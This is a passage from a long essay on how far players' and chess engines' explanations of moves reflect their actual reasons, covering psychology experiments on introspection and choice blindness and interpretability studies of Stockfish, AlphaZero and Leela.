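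Writers can also pick the wrong move to blame for a loss. When Hübner lost to Kasparov in 1985, the English grandmaster Raymond Keene called Hübner's retreat 14…Qd8 inexplicable and asked why he hadn't played 14…a5. Kasparov later showed that 14…a5 fails to 15. bxa5 Rxa5 16. Rxb6, and called the retreat an excellent idea. Kasparov thought Hübner had gone wrong on moves 27 and 30, which drew no comment in two British magazines.

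William Hartston, an English international master, wrote in 1980 that most players who annotate their own games give in to the temptation to justify their decisions instead of explaining them. He pointed out that chess isn't entirely logical, and that annotators feel obliged to present their decisions as clear-cut only after they know the result. A player who hesitated between two moves while running short of time may later write that one was clearly better. The justifications can be excellent and still leave out why the player stopped hesitating.

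Hartston made an exception for two great players, the Dane Bent Larsen and Tal, whose notes he trusted completely. This seems to conflict with the joke about Tal's variations, but both could be right. Tal may have been candid in his written notes but more inventive in conversation, or he may have been honest about his judgements but careless about which lines he had seen at the board.

Kasparov's book *The Test of Time* offers a partial remedy. He clearly marked his second thoughts about his old notes, so readers can see where he changed his mind. He wrote even the original notes after the games, however, so they can show how his opinions developed but not what he was thinking when he moved.

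### A familiar mate and a shorter one

Psychologists have caught strong players making sincere errors by using an effect that the American psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated in 1942. He asked people to measure out water with jugs of different sizes. In an example from Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the biggest jug, pour off 21 units, then pour off 3 twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several problems of this kind, Luchins asked for 20 units from jugs holding 23, 49 and 3. The practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but filling the 23-unit jug and pouring off 3 is much quicker.

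After practising a long method, more than 80 per cent of Luchins's participants missed a quicker one. Luchins then set a problem that only the quick method could solve, and 64 per cent of the participants failed it, compared with 5 per cent of people who hadn't practised the long method. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the same effect in 34 strong chess players. They didn't need to give the players any practice, because the position contained a pattern that every strong player already knows. The players had unlimited time, thought aloud, and had to find the shortest way for White to win. There were two forced mates:

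- Mate in five: 1. Qe6+ Kh8 2. Nf7+ Kg8 3. Nh6++ Kh8 4. Qg8+ Rxg8 5. Nf7#
- Mate in three: 1. Qe6+ Kh8 2. Qh6 Rd7 3. Qxh7#

Young players learn the longer one as the "smothered mate". On move 3, the knight and queen give check together, as the two plus signs show, and the black king has to go back to the corner. White then gives up the queen on g8. The king can't take it because the knight guards that square, so the rook must. The knight returns to f7 and gives mate, because the king's own rook and pawns block its escape.

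In the shorter solution, the queen goes to h6 and threatens mate on h7, supported by the knight on g5, and on g7, supported by White's bishop on b2. Black's g-pawn can't capture the queen because that would expose the king to the bishop. Black can defend one of the two squares, but White mates on the other. If Black answers the first check with 1…Kf8 instead, 2. Nxh7 is mate.

The researchers also prepared a control position, with Black's bishop moved from c6 to h5. From there the bishop guards f7, so the smothered mate no longer works, but the mate in three still does. If the bishop drops back to g6 to shield h7, the queen mates by capturing on g7. Players who missed the mate in three in the original position then tried the control position. Three groups of weaker players saw only the control.

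| Players | Number | Found the mate in three when both mates worked | Found it when only that mate worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 8 | not tested | 0% |

The candidate masters were capable of finding the shorter mate, but none of them did while the familiar one was available. The researchers estimated that the familiar solution made strong players perform like players rated about 600 points lower. That estimate is based on small groups. For example, it treats the success rate of masters (two out of 11) as comparable to that of class B players (one out of eight).

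All 34 players noticed the smothered mate first, then looked for a shorter one. The grandmasters found the shorter mate after a median of seven more seconds. The players who failed to find it searched for eight or nine seconds, so giving up sooner does not explain their failure.

Other experts greatly underestimated the effect. The researchers showed 12 of them both solutions and asked them to predict how many players would find the shorter mate. Their predictions were 86 per cent of international masters, 74 per cent of masters and 59 per cent of candidate masters, but the actual figures were 50, 18 and 0 per cent.

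The smothered mate is unusually memorable, and the two solutions don't diverge until White's second move, so players had to find the better one in an imagined position. The researchers therefore ran further experiments with more ordinary problems, in which the better move was available immediately. According to *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), a later review by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, the familiar solution hindered players about as much in those problems.

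### Where the players were looking

In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same researchers recorded players' eye movements as they worked on the mating problem. They gave the original position to one group of candidate masters and the control position to another. Again, nobody in the first group found the mate in three, and everybody in the second group did.

The players with the original position said they had looked for a shorter win after spotting the smothered mate. But until they announced their answer, their eyes stayed mostly on f7, g8 and g5, which matter for the smothered mate, and spent little time on b2, g7, h6 and h7, which matter for the shorter one. The players with the control position divided their attention about equally at first, and turned to the important squares shortly before they found the solution.

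Bilalić and McLeod say in Scientific American that the players were shocked to learn that the short mate had been there all along. One insisted that it must have been a different problem. This suggests they really believed they had searched properly.

Eye movements don't show exactly what a player is thinking, because a player can look at one square while thinking about another, especially when imagining a position two moves ahead. The players may also have been trying to speed up the smothered mate, which would have kept their eyes on the same squares. And the researchers counted g5 as important only for the longer mate, although the knight there also supports the queen on h7 in the shorter one. The eye movements alone would be weak evidence of a blind spot, but they are more convincing together with the control position, where moving one bishop was enough for every player to find the shorter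 mate.

The players were probably telling the truth when they said they were looking for a shorter win, since they kept thinking after they had found a good answer. But they were wrong to believe that they were looking with an open mind. They were still right about the merit of the move they chose, because the smothered mate wins by force, and both solutions even begin with the same move. A player who said "I played Qe6+ because it leads to mate" would be giving a sound justification, and very likely the actual reason for the move.

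Suppose a player explains a five-move win after missing a mate in three. In a post-mortem, an opponent could check all five moves and find nothing wrong. If the player added "I looked for something quicker", the opponent could find the mate in three and prove that the search had failed. But neither of them could tell from the board how narrow the search had been.

### When the familiar move is a blunder

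Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, studied when players escape a familiar idea. They gave 17 experts and 17 unrated club players up to three minutes to choose a move in each of four positions. Every position contained a check that looked like the start of a familiar mate, but the mate didn't work. In one position the check was a good move, but a knight move elsewhere was better. In the other three, the check was a blunder.

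Eight players in each group chose the familiar check when it was good but second-best, so expertise didn't help. When the check was a blunder, no expert and only a minority of club players chose it. This is probably because a player who examines a blunder soon sees what is wrong with it and looks for another move, whereas a good second-best move has no obvious flaw to make the player keep looking.

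The players who chose the good check kept looking at that corner of the board, while the nine experts who found better moves gradually looked at it less. Sheridan and Reingold caution against relying only on the total time a player spends looking at an area, because it doesn't show how many looks there were or how long each one lasted. Some successful experts glanced back at the familiar corner to see how their new move would affect the pieces there, and their looks were shorter and more frequent than those of players who were stuck.

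After the experiment, the players described what they had thought about the familiar move. Of the eight experts who chose the good check, two had not ruled out that it led to mate. Their reason was false, like Clara's when she played Nf7+, but it may well have been why they moved. The other six said, correctly, that the check improved White's position, and several admitted they weren't sure it was best. These are reasonable explanations of the move, but they don't explain why the players didn't think of the knight. A player's explanation of an oversight is probably least reliable when the move they chose was good, because they had little reason to question their search.

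### Explanations that an outsider could have given

Long before these experiments, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) made the much broader claim that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked for a reason, they look for a plausible cause and report it, and this feels to them like remembering. They are often right, because the plausible cause is often the real one.

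In one study, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named things such as a detergent. Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". Eight such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember almost all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that their mother used Tide.

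Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier that is closer to finding a chess move. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most then solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. A psychology professor who took part said the solution came from imagining monkeys swinging through trees. Some participants had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found didn't help anyone. All of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not.

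If people infer their own reasons, an outsider should be able to infer them just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a file on a woman applying to be a counsellor. They varied five details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants judged the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. People who had not seen the file guessed how such details would influence them.

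When participants reported what had influenced their judgement of her intelligence, their reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual influences, but the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. The participants' correlations were much lower for how much they liked her (−0.31), how sympathetic she seemed (0.14) and how flexible she seemed (0.11), and the outsiders did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

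Few post-mortems, as they stand, show that players know more about their own reasons than an observer could guess. Nisbett and Wilson noted that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can describe with some accuracy how they weigh evidence, but thought these experts might only be repeating rules they had been taught. Chess players also learn which reasons are considered good ones. A player who says "I wanted the two bishops" may be right, but another master could have given the same reason after a glance at the position. One could test whether the player knows more by asking both for the reason and checking whose answer better predicts what the player does when the two bishops are no longer available.

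Nunn's experience suggests that players sometimes know more about their moves than annotators do. He told Winter that when other people annotated his games, he could scarcely believe they were writing about the same game. Nunn might have had a different theory of his moves and no better access to their causes, but a player can at least remember considering a line that no annotator thought of.

Chess also differs from the stocking experiment because moves usually vary in quality. The stockings were identical, so anyone who said they chose a pair for its better quality had to be wrong. Strong players have spent years learning to respond to differences in quality between moves, so when they give a good reason for a good move, that reason is much more likely to have played a part in the choice.

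Even the stocking buyers may have been partly right. Suppose the pair on the right seemed better made because people looked at it last. "It seemed better made" would accurately report their motivating reason, and the pair's placement would explain why it seemed that way. Similarly, a candidate master can correctly say "I chose the smothered mate because I saw nothing shorter" without knowing why nothing shorter came to mind.

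### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Each participant saw 15 pairs, but in three of them the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph they hadn't chosen. According to the group's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011), a second card showing the opposite face was hidden behind the first.

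Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent counting suspicions they mentioned later. In the other cases they explained why they preferred the face in their hand. Some praised a detail, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen didn't have, so that detail can't have been the basis of their choice. A vaguer answer, such as "she looks friendly", might have been true of both faces.

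The researchers compared these explanations with the ones people gave for their real choices and found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to say so.

In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick with supermarket shoppers, who tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The researchers secretly switched the two, let the shoppers sample their "choice" again and asked why they preferred it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even with pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or mango and Pernod (aniseed) tea, they detected no more than half.

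These rates probably don't apply to chess. People have little reason to remember which of two strangers they found more attractive, whereas players write down their moves, which affect the rest of the game. A grandmaster would notice if someone misreported which piece they had moved. But a player's reasons are easier to forget than the move. The experiments give us good reason not to trust an explanation just because it sounds sincere and detailed.

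### Asking sooner and asking more carefully

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended a limited use of verbal reports in "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980) and their book *Protocol Analysis* (1984). They argued that people can say what they are currently attending to because it is in short-term memory. Putting these thoughts into words may slow people down, but it need not change what they think next. Immediately after a task lasting a few seconds, people can still recall much of what they were thinking. Later, they have to reconstruct it, and may forget steps or confuse them with steps from other occasions and with what they know about such tasks.

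Asking "why?" adds another difficulty. A player thinking aloud can say "knight takes, bishop takes, no, that loses a rook" without explaining anything, but a player asked to justify a move must come up with an explanation, which may never have been among their thoughts. Ericsson and Simon thought that many of the failures Nisbett and Wilson described came from questions that forced people to speculate. No single shopper could have observed that people preferred stockings on the right, because the pattern appeared only when the researchers compared many shoppers' choices. The shoppers could still have said that they didn't know, but nearly all of them denied that the stockings' position had influenced them.

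On this view, de Groot's think-aloud sessions are better evidence of what players thought than a post-mortem is. In a post-mortem, players speak hours after some of the decisions, know the result, and mostly answer questions about why they played a move.

Bilalić and colleagues followed Ericsson and Simon's procedure in their first experiment, so their results also show its limits. The players said they had seen the smothered mate first, and there is no reason to doubt it. Their comments on how they were searching were much less reliable, even though they made them during the search. A think-aloud protocol is therefore good evidence that a player considered a line, but poor evidence that they gave the alternatives a fair chance.

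Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) gave a more optimistic reply. Nisbett and Wilson had admitted that they hadn't tested people who had been interrupted mid-thought or coached in introspection. Petitmengin's group repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer first helped the participant go back over the moment of choosing. The interviewer avoided asking for reasons and asked how the choice had happened, for example what the participant had looked at first. With this help, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps, whereas those in the original experiment had missed about 80 per cent.

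This shows that careful questions can greatly improve people's memory of a choice, but not that their explanations became correct. The interview made people spend longer recalling the face they had chosen, which would by itself make a different face easier to notice. A chess coach could still use the method by asking "which piece did you look at first?" or "when did you stop considering the rook move?" before asking why the player chose the move. The answers might help a player remember a discarded candidate, but they could hardly reveal one that never came to mind, such as the mate in three that some players missed.

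### What skilled players remember of their moves

Strong players may also have less to remember. In sports such as golf, some psychologists have found that experts can describe how to perform a stroke in general better than beginners, but remember less about a stroke they have just made. The usual explanation is that practice makes the action automatic, so experts pay less attention to its steps. In a master's thesis, *An Analysis of Expertise-Induced Amnesia*, Barr (2024) tested whether the same is true of chess.

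Barr recruited 15 players rated above 1900 and 15 rated below 1400. Some had four minutes for each move in normal positions, some had 40 seconds, and some had four minutes in positions with the pieces placed at random. Each player made four moves. After each of the first two, Barr asked for their analysis of the position, and after each of the last two, he asked them to describe the move as if to a friend who wanted to repeat it exactly. He then counted how many of de Groot's four phases of thought (orientation, exploration, investigation and proof) appeared in each answer.

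| Players in normal positions | Phases in the analysis | Phases in the description of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger, 4 minutes | 75% | 45% |
| Stronger, 40 seconds | 82.5% | 25% |
| Weaker, 4 minutes | 47.5% | 42.5% |
| Weaker, 40 seconds | 47.5% | 35% |

The stronger players who had 40 seconds gave the most detailed analyses and the least detailed descriptions of their moves. Barr concluded that skilled chess players have this kind of amnesia. But with four minutes, the stronger players described slightly more than the weaker ones, contrary to his prediction. Each group had only five people, so one or two forgetful players could have made a large difference.

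A detailed explanation did not guarantee a good move. One of the stronger players, given four minutes for de Groot's Position A, explained that moving the queen to h4 would create nasty threats against Black's king, and gave reasons against three other moves. No one in that group found 1. Bxd5 or any of the other moves Stockfish preferred.

The bigger problem is that Barr changed the question halfway through. The analyses and the descriptions also concerned different positions, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to memory. Asked to help a friend repeat the move, some players took the request literally. One wrote only that the queen had gone to b6, one square diagonally to the right and upwards. The friend could have repeated the move from that description, and the player might still have remembered exactly why they had made it.

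## What a chess engine's choice rests on, and how far human concepts explain it

Barr could not tell how much his players had forgotten, because nobody had a record of what they thought during the game. An engine can record every position it examines and the score it gives each one, and this record doesn't depend on recall or on who won. But having the record doesn't guarantee that anyone can work out from it why the engine chose its move.

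### A tree of two moves

Suppose White is choosing between taking a pawn on b7 with the queen and making a quiet rook move to e1. Black has two sensible replies to each. The engine plays out all four sequences and scores the final positions in centipawns, with positive numbers favouring White.

| White's move | Black's reply | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Qxb7 | develops a bishop | +180 |
| Qxb7 | traps the queen with a knight | −350 |
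| Re1 | advances a pawn | +40 |
| Re1 | retreats a bishop | +25 |

The engine assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. That makes Qxb7 worth −350 and Re1 worth +25, so White plays Re1. This procedure is called minimax, because Black minimises the score and White maximises it. In a deeper tree, the engine works back from the final positions. It gives each earlier position the lowest score among the positions that can follow it if Black is to move, or the highest if White is to move, until every move in the current position has a score.

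A tree this small gives a reason for the move. White played Re1 because Qxb7 loses the queen. The tree also shows which scores the choice depended on. If the +180 had been +900, the engine would still have played Re1, but if the −350 had been +30, it would have taken the pawn. This test would separate Anna from Ben and Clara, and an engine has the advantage that anyone can reset it and run the same decision again.

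The engine doesn't need all four scores. Once it has valued Re1 at +25 and found the reply to Qxb7 that traps the queen, it skips Black's other reply, which can't make the capture better than Re1. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. Even with it, Stockfish evaluates about 20 million positions per move, according to Pálsson's 2024 doctoral thesis at Reykjavík University, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*.

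### Where the scores come from

Stockfish used to score positions with a formula that people had written:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Each c measures one feature, such as material, mobility, king safety or passed pawns, and each w is its weight. A programmer could split a score of +25 into, for example, +40 for mobility and −15 for king safety. Human players mention these same features, and the breakdown contained exactly the terms the engine had added up.

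Stockfish 12 introduced a neural network as an alternative to the old formula, which made the engine about 80 rating points stronger, and version 16.1 removed the formula altogether. The network turns the position into a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, the last of which produces the score. Each layer combines the numbers using weights set by training, and no single weight represents king safety.

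Pálsson and his supervisor, Yngvi Björnsson, compared Stockfish's neural network with its old formula while the engine still had both. A weighted sum of the old features accounted for about half of the variation in the network's scores. The two differed most in how they treated king safety, and the network's scores also reflected some threats that the old formula could detect only with a search.

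The neural network in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, has two outputs. The value predicts the result of the game, and the policy gives each legal move a probability. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine usually called Leela, works in the same way. The search explores a move more often if the policy gives it a high probability or if the positions it leads to have good values, and the engine plays the move it has explored most (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). The policy therefore picks out candidate moves, as Kotov wanted players to do themselves. As a result, AlphaZero needs to search only about 20,000 positions per move, but explaining its choice involves two sets of numbers instead of one.

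### Kasparov's request for Deep Blue's logs

In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, in a six-game match in New York. In the second game, Deep Blue could have invaded with its queen and won pawns, but it played the quiet 37. Be4, which left Black with no active play. Kasparov found the move suspiciously human and asked to see the machine's logs. IBM refused during the match but later published them online.

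Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person reading one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to get through that many. The logs IBM published were far shorter because they mostly gave the preferred line and its score at successive depths.

Kasparov wanted to know whether a person had chosen 37. Be4. A log is relevant evidence about that, but it is little help in understanding why the move was good. The complete record would be a faithful account of the choice, but the reason would be spread across billions of comparisons. A shortened record leaves out nearly all of them and ends in a score that itself needs explaining.

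### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

One way to shorten the record is to look for familiar ideas in the network. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, did this with probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). A probe is a simple formula that estimates a feature of the position, such as whether a player has two bishops, from the numbers inside the network. AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers. The probe takes a weighted sum of these, with most of the weights held at zero to limit how much the probe can compute by itself.

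The researchers took positions from 100,000 recorded games and probed every layer of AlphaZero's network, at many stages of training, for the features in Stockfish 8's hand-written formula and 116 others of their own. They scored each probe by r², which is 1 if the probe predicts a feature perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall score, r² was above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards once training was well under way. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it had not picked up these features by imitating people.

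Early in training, material alone predicted much of AlphaZero's value output, while king safety and mobility became important much later. Probes for threats were most accurate in an early layer and much less accurate in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information for something else and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

In the 12 positions where the probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish, White could take Black's queen. These positions typically came halfway through a queen exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because its search plays exchanges out before scoring them, but AlphaZero's network has to allow for it. "White is better" therefore meant slightly different things in the two programs, because they divided the work between search and evaluation differently.

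*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* repeated the method on open-source chess networks and got similar results. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, but the deeper layers may still contain these ideas in a form the method misses, as with AlphaZero's threats.

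### Readable but not necessarily used

A successful probe shows that information is available in the network, but not that it affects the move. The input to AlphaZero's network includes the location of every piece, so a probe can recover the number of White's pawns even from an untrained network. A probe could probably also detect whether White has five pawns on dark squares, even if that has never influenced a move.

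McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may also pick up something that merely tends to accompany the concept. The usual remedy is to change the concept and see what happens, but changing one feature of a chess position changes others, as with the queen on b8. Changing the numbers inside the network instead may produce a combination that no real position would produce, and the output may then make no sense.

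To measure how much a concept matters to play, Pálsson trained Stockfish's network on data from which he had removed positions showing that concept, such as an extra queen or the advantage of two bishops. He then had this network play matches against one trained normally. A larger loss of rating points meant that the concept was more important.

A probe's accuracy was only a moderate guide to a concept's importance, with correlations of about 0.7 across the concepts tested. Importance correlated more strongly, at 0.92, with how much harder the concept became to read once the network had been trained without it, presumably because this measure leaves out whatever a probe can read straight off the board. Pálsson plotted only six concepts, so both figures are rough.

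### Look-ahead inside Leela

Leela's policy network can choose a move without any search, in a single pass through its 15 layers, and is still rated above 2600 on Lichess. It might rely entirely on recognising patterns, or it might work out future moves within that pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested which it does in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by intervening in the network as well as probing it.

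In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board. If it looks ahead, the numbers for h4 should affect its choice of first move, even though no piece lands there until White's second move.

The researchers made a slightly altered copy of each puzzle in which the right move was no longer so good. They ran the network on both versions, then copied its internal numbers for one square from the altered run into the original. This should make little difference if the square is unimportant. For the square of White's second move, copying the numbers in a middle layer had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the destination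 of the first move, would typically have cut it only to about 37 per cent.

They also found a connection that often carries information from the square of White's second move back to that of the first. Its strength is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, yet setting it to zero was enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict White's second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent when used on a copy of the network with random weights.

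This is much better evidence than a probe alone, because damaging the information changed the choice. However, Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 difficult puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, so their results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line per puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line, though this varies greatly with the position.

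### Solutions that the network finds and doesn't play

Even look-ahead that influences the output may not decide the move. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move Leela's network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer ranked the right move first, but the final output favored a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

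The researchers repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 such puzzles and found that the look-ahead was still working, with the same signs of future moves but somewhat smaller effects. In 97 per cent of the puzzles, the network's value output also rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move it chose. But 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

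Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in the puzzles they studied. To test this, they adjusted the numbers in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

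Suppose someone probes the network in one of these puzzles and reports that the network has computed a knight sacrifice leading to mate. The report would be true, but the network plays a quiet move instead. By contrast, there is no sign that the candidate masters who missed the mate in three ever found it.

The full engine is less affected because it also searches. Given enough time, Leela finds the correct move in these puzzles, but the policy's bias toward safe moves makes the search take longer. An explanation of the network's first choice may therefore be wrong about the move the engine finally plays.

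### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can only find concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people might not have. They compared AlphaZero's internal numbers along strong and weak lines of play and searched for directions that separated the two. The final version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes such a concept as a vector, a particular pattern of numbers inside the network.

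Many such patterns would be useless to a person, so the researchers kept a concept only if another program could learn it and it was more evident in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. They then tested whether four grandmasters could learn the concepts. The players first tried to solve positions that illustrated a concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and finally tried new ones. All four did better on the final positions than on the first.

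The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without needing anyone to put them into words, much as Silman's aspiring master learns from 100,000 games, only faster. This suggests that strong players can learn more from a machine than the vocabulary of weak squares and exposed kings can express. But four players is a very small group, and they may have picked up something general about AlphaZero's style instead of the particular concept. A grandmaster's better score also doesn't show why AlphaZero played a given move. That would require evidence that the concept affected the choice.

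### Dividing the evaluation among the pieces

Researchers can also study only how an engine's scores change, without looking inside it. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) gives each piece a share of the evaluation. SHAP is a general method for dividing a program's output among its inputs, based on a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members.

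Spinnato's simplest example has a white king on f3, white rooks on e3 and e4, a black king on c7 and a black queen on c6. After converting Stockfish's score with the Lichess formula, he gets a winning chance of 50 per cent for White. To find the queen's share, one starts with the bare kings, also 50 per cent, and adds the three other pieces in every possible order:

- In two of the six orders the queen comes first, and White's chance falls from 50 to 1.7 per cent, a loss of 48.3 points.
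- In one order it follows only the rook on e4, and the chance falls from 98.3 to 27.7 per cent, a loss of 70.6.
- In one order it follows only the rook on e3, and the chance falls from 98 to 28.3 per cent, a loss of 69.7.
- In two orders it comes last, and the chance falls from 99.7 to 50 per cent, a loss of 49.7.

The average loss is (2 × 48.3 + 70.6 + 69.7 + 2 × 49.7) / 6 = 56 points. Each rook's share is +28, so the three shares sum to zero and leave White at 50 per cent.

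This averaging deals with a problem that the simpler test couldn't handle. With the queen off the board, either rook alone is enough to win, so removing one lowers White's chance of winning by less than two points. That makes each rook look almost worthless, just as Eva's habit hid her good reason. By averaging over the orders, SHAP gives each rook about 25 points. But it does this by a rule for sharing credit, and it wouldn't distinguish Eva from Dan.

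In more complicated positions, the shares often match what a coach would point out. In one, a white rook with open lines gets 56 points and a black rook shut in by pawns gets 32. In another, a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour, because without it White could checkmate Black in several of the altered positions.

Removing pieces can also produce illegal positions. If a side would be giving checkmate on its own turn, Spinnato changes whose turn it is, and if that doesn't help, he scores the position as a draw. Some of the shares therefore depend on positions that could never arise, or on scores calculated with the other side to move. The method also explains only how Stockfish evaluates a position, not why it chooses one move over another. A rook may have the largest share in a position where the best move is with a pawn.

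### Explaining one move against another

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, compare two moves by asking what tends to become true after the better one but not after the worse one. The answer has to be a motif, a recurring feature that players could name, such as a passed pawn or a restricted knight. A language model writes each motif as a small program that returns True or False for a given board, so anyone can check it on new positions.

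The researchers took 100 positions from master games in which the best move kept an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns and the alternative lost it. Stockfish played on from both moves in several ways until the position was quiet. For each starting position, this gave 12 "positive" boards after the better move and 12 "negative" boards after the worse one. The researchers showed the language model four of each and tested its motifs on the rest.

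Two sets of boards can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the advantage. In one example, the better move was a pawn capture on d4 and the alternative was a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" was true of the positive boards and false of the negative ones, but it hardly explains why White stands better. To catch such motifs, Press and Golubev added eight "nearby negatives" to each test. These are boards reached after the better move, once the player has made a later mistake and lost the advantage. In the nearby negative they show, the pawn is still on d6, so the motif wrongly classifies the board as positive.

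A motif's score is the lowest of its accuracies on the positive, negative and nearby negative boards. If it is right about seven of eight positives, six of eight negatives and two of eight nearby negatives, it scores 25 per cent.

The researchers got poor results when they simply asked language models for motifs. Anthropic's Fable 5, for instance, proposed checking for a white queen on d1 and a black one on a5. Their own method, BinProp, first builds a collection of general motifs. In each of 100 rounds, the model proposes a motif and a program tests it on 200,000 positions, half of them clearly better for the player to move and half clearly worse. "Ahead in material" is true of 61.5 per cent of the better positions and 5.5 per cent of the worse ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if the gap is more than one point and the motif doesn't largely repeat a stronger one.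 To explain a particular move, it picks up to three motifs that fit the eight example boards and have large gaps.

| Language model | Average score when simply asked | Average score with BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
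| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |

Every model improved, though DeepSeek's gain was small enough to be chance. The scores are still low. Tossing a coin for every board would average about 35 per cent, since it would get roughly half of each group right and a little less in the worst one. The motifs average less than that because many give the same answer for every board in a group, and a motif that is true of every nearby negative scores zero. So the table shows that BinProp's motifs are less brittle than the others, but not that a typical one can tell a good position from a similar bad one.

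A test by Press and Golubev gives better evidence that the scores measure something useful. They built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs and had them choose between Stockfish's best line and a weaker one. Evaluators built from higher-scoring sets chose Stockfish's line more often, with a correlation of 0.66. Press and Golubev also tried an earlier method, which gives a language model the concepts that probes find in Leela. With Fable 5 this method scored 5.1 per cent, though they had to translate its commentary into code to test it, and counted failed translations as zero.

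BinProp does not use Stockfish's internal calculations. As Press and Golubev say, its score measures how well motifs distinguish good positions from bad ones, not whether they reproduce the engine's reasoning. If another engine scored positions identically using a completely different calculation, BinProp would explain its moves in the same words. Its explanations are justifications, checked more carefully than most annotations.

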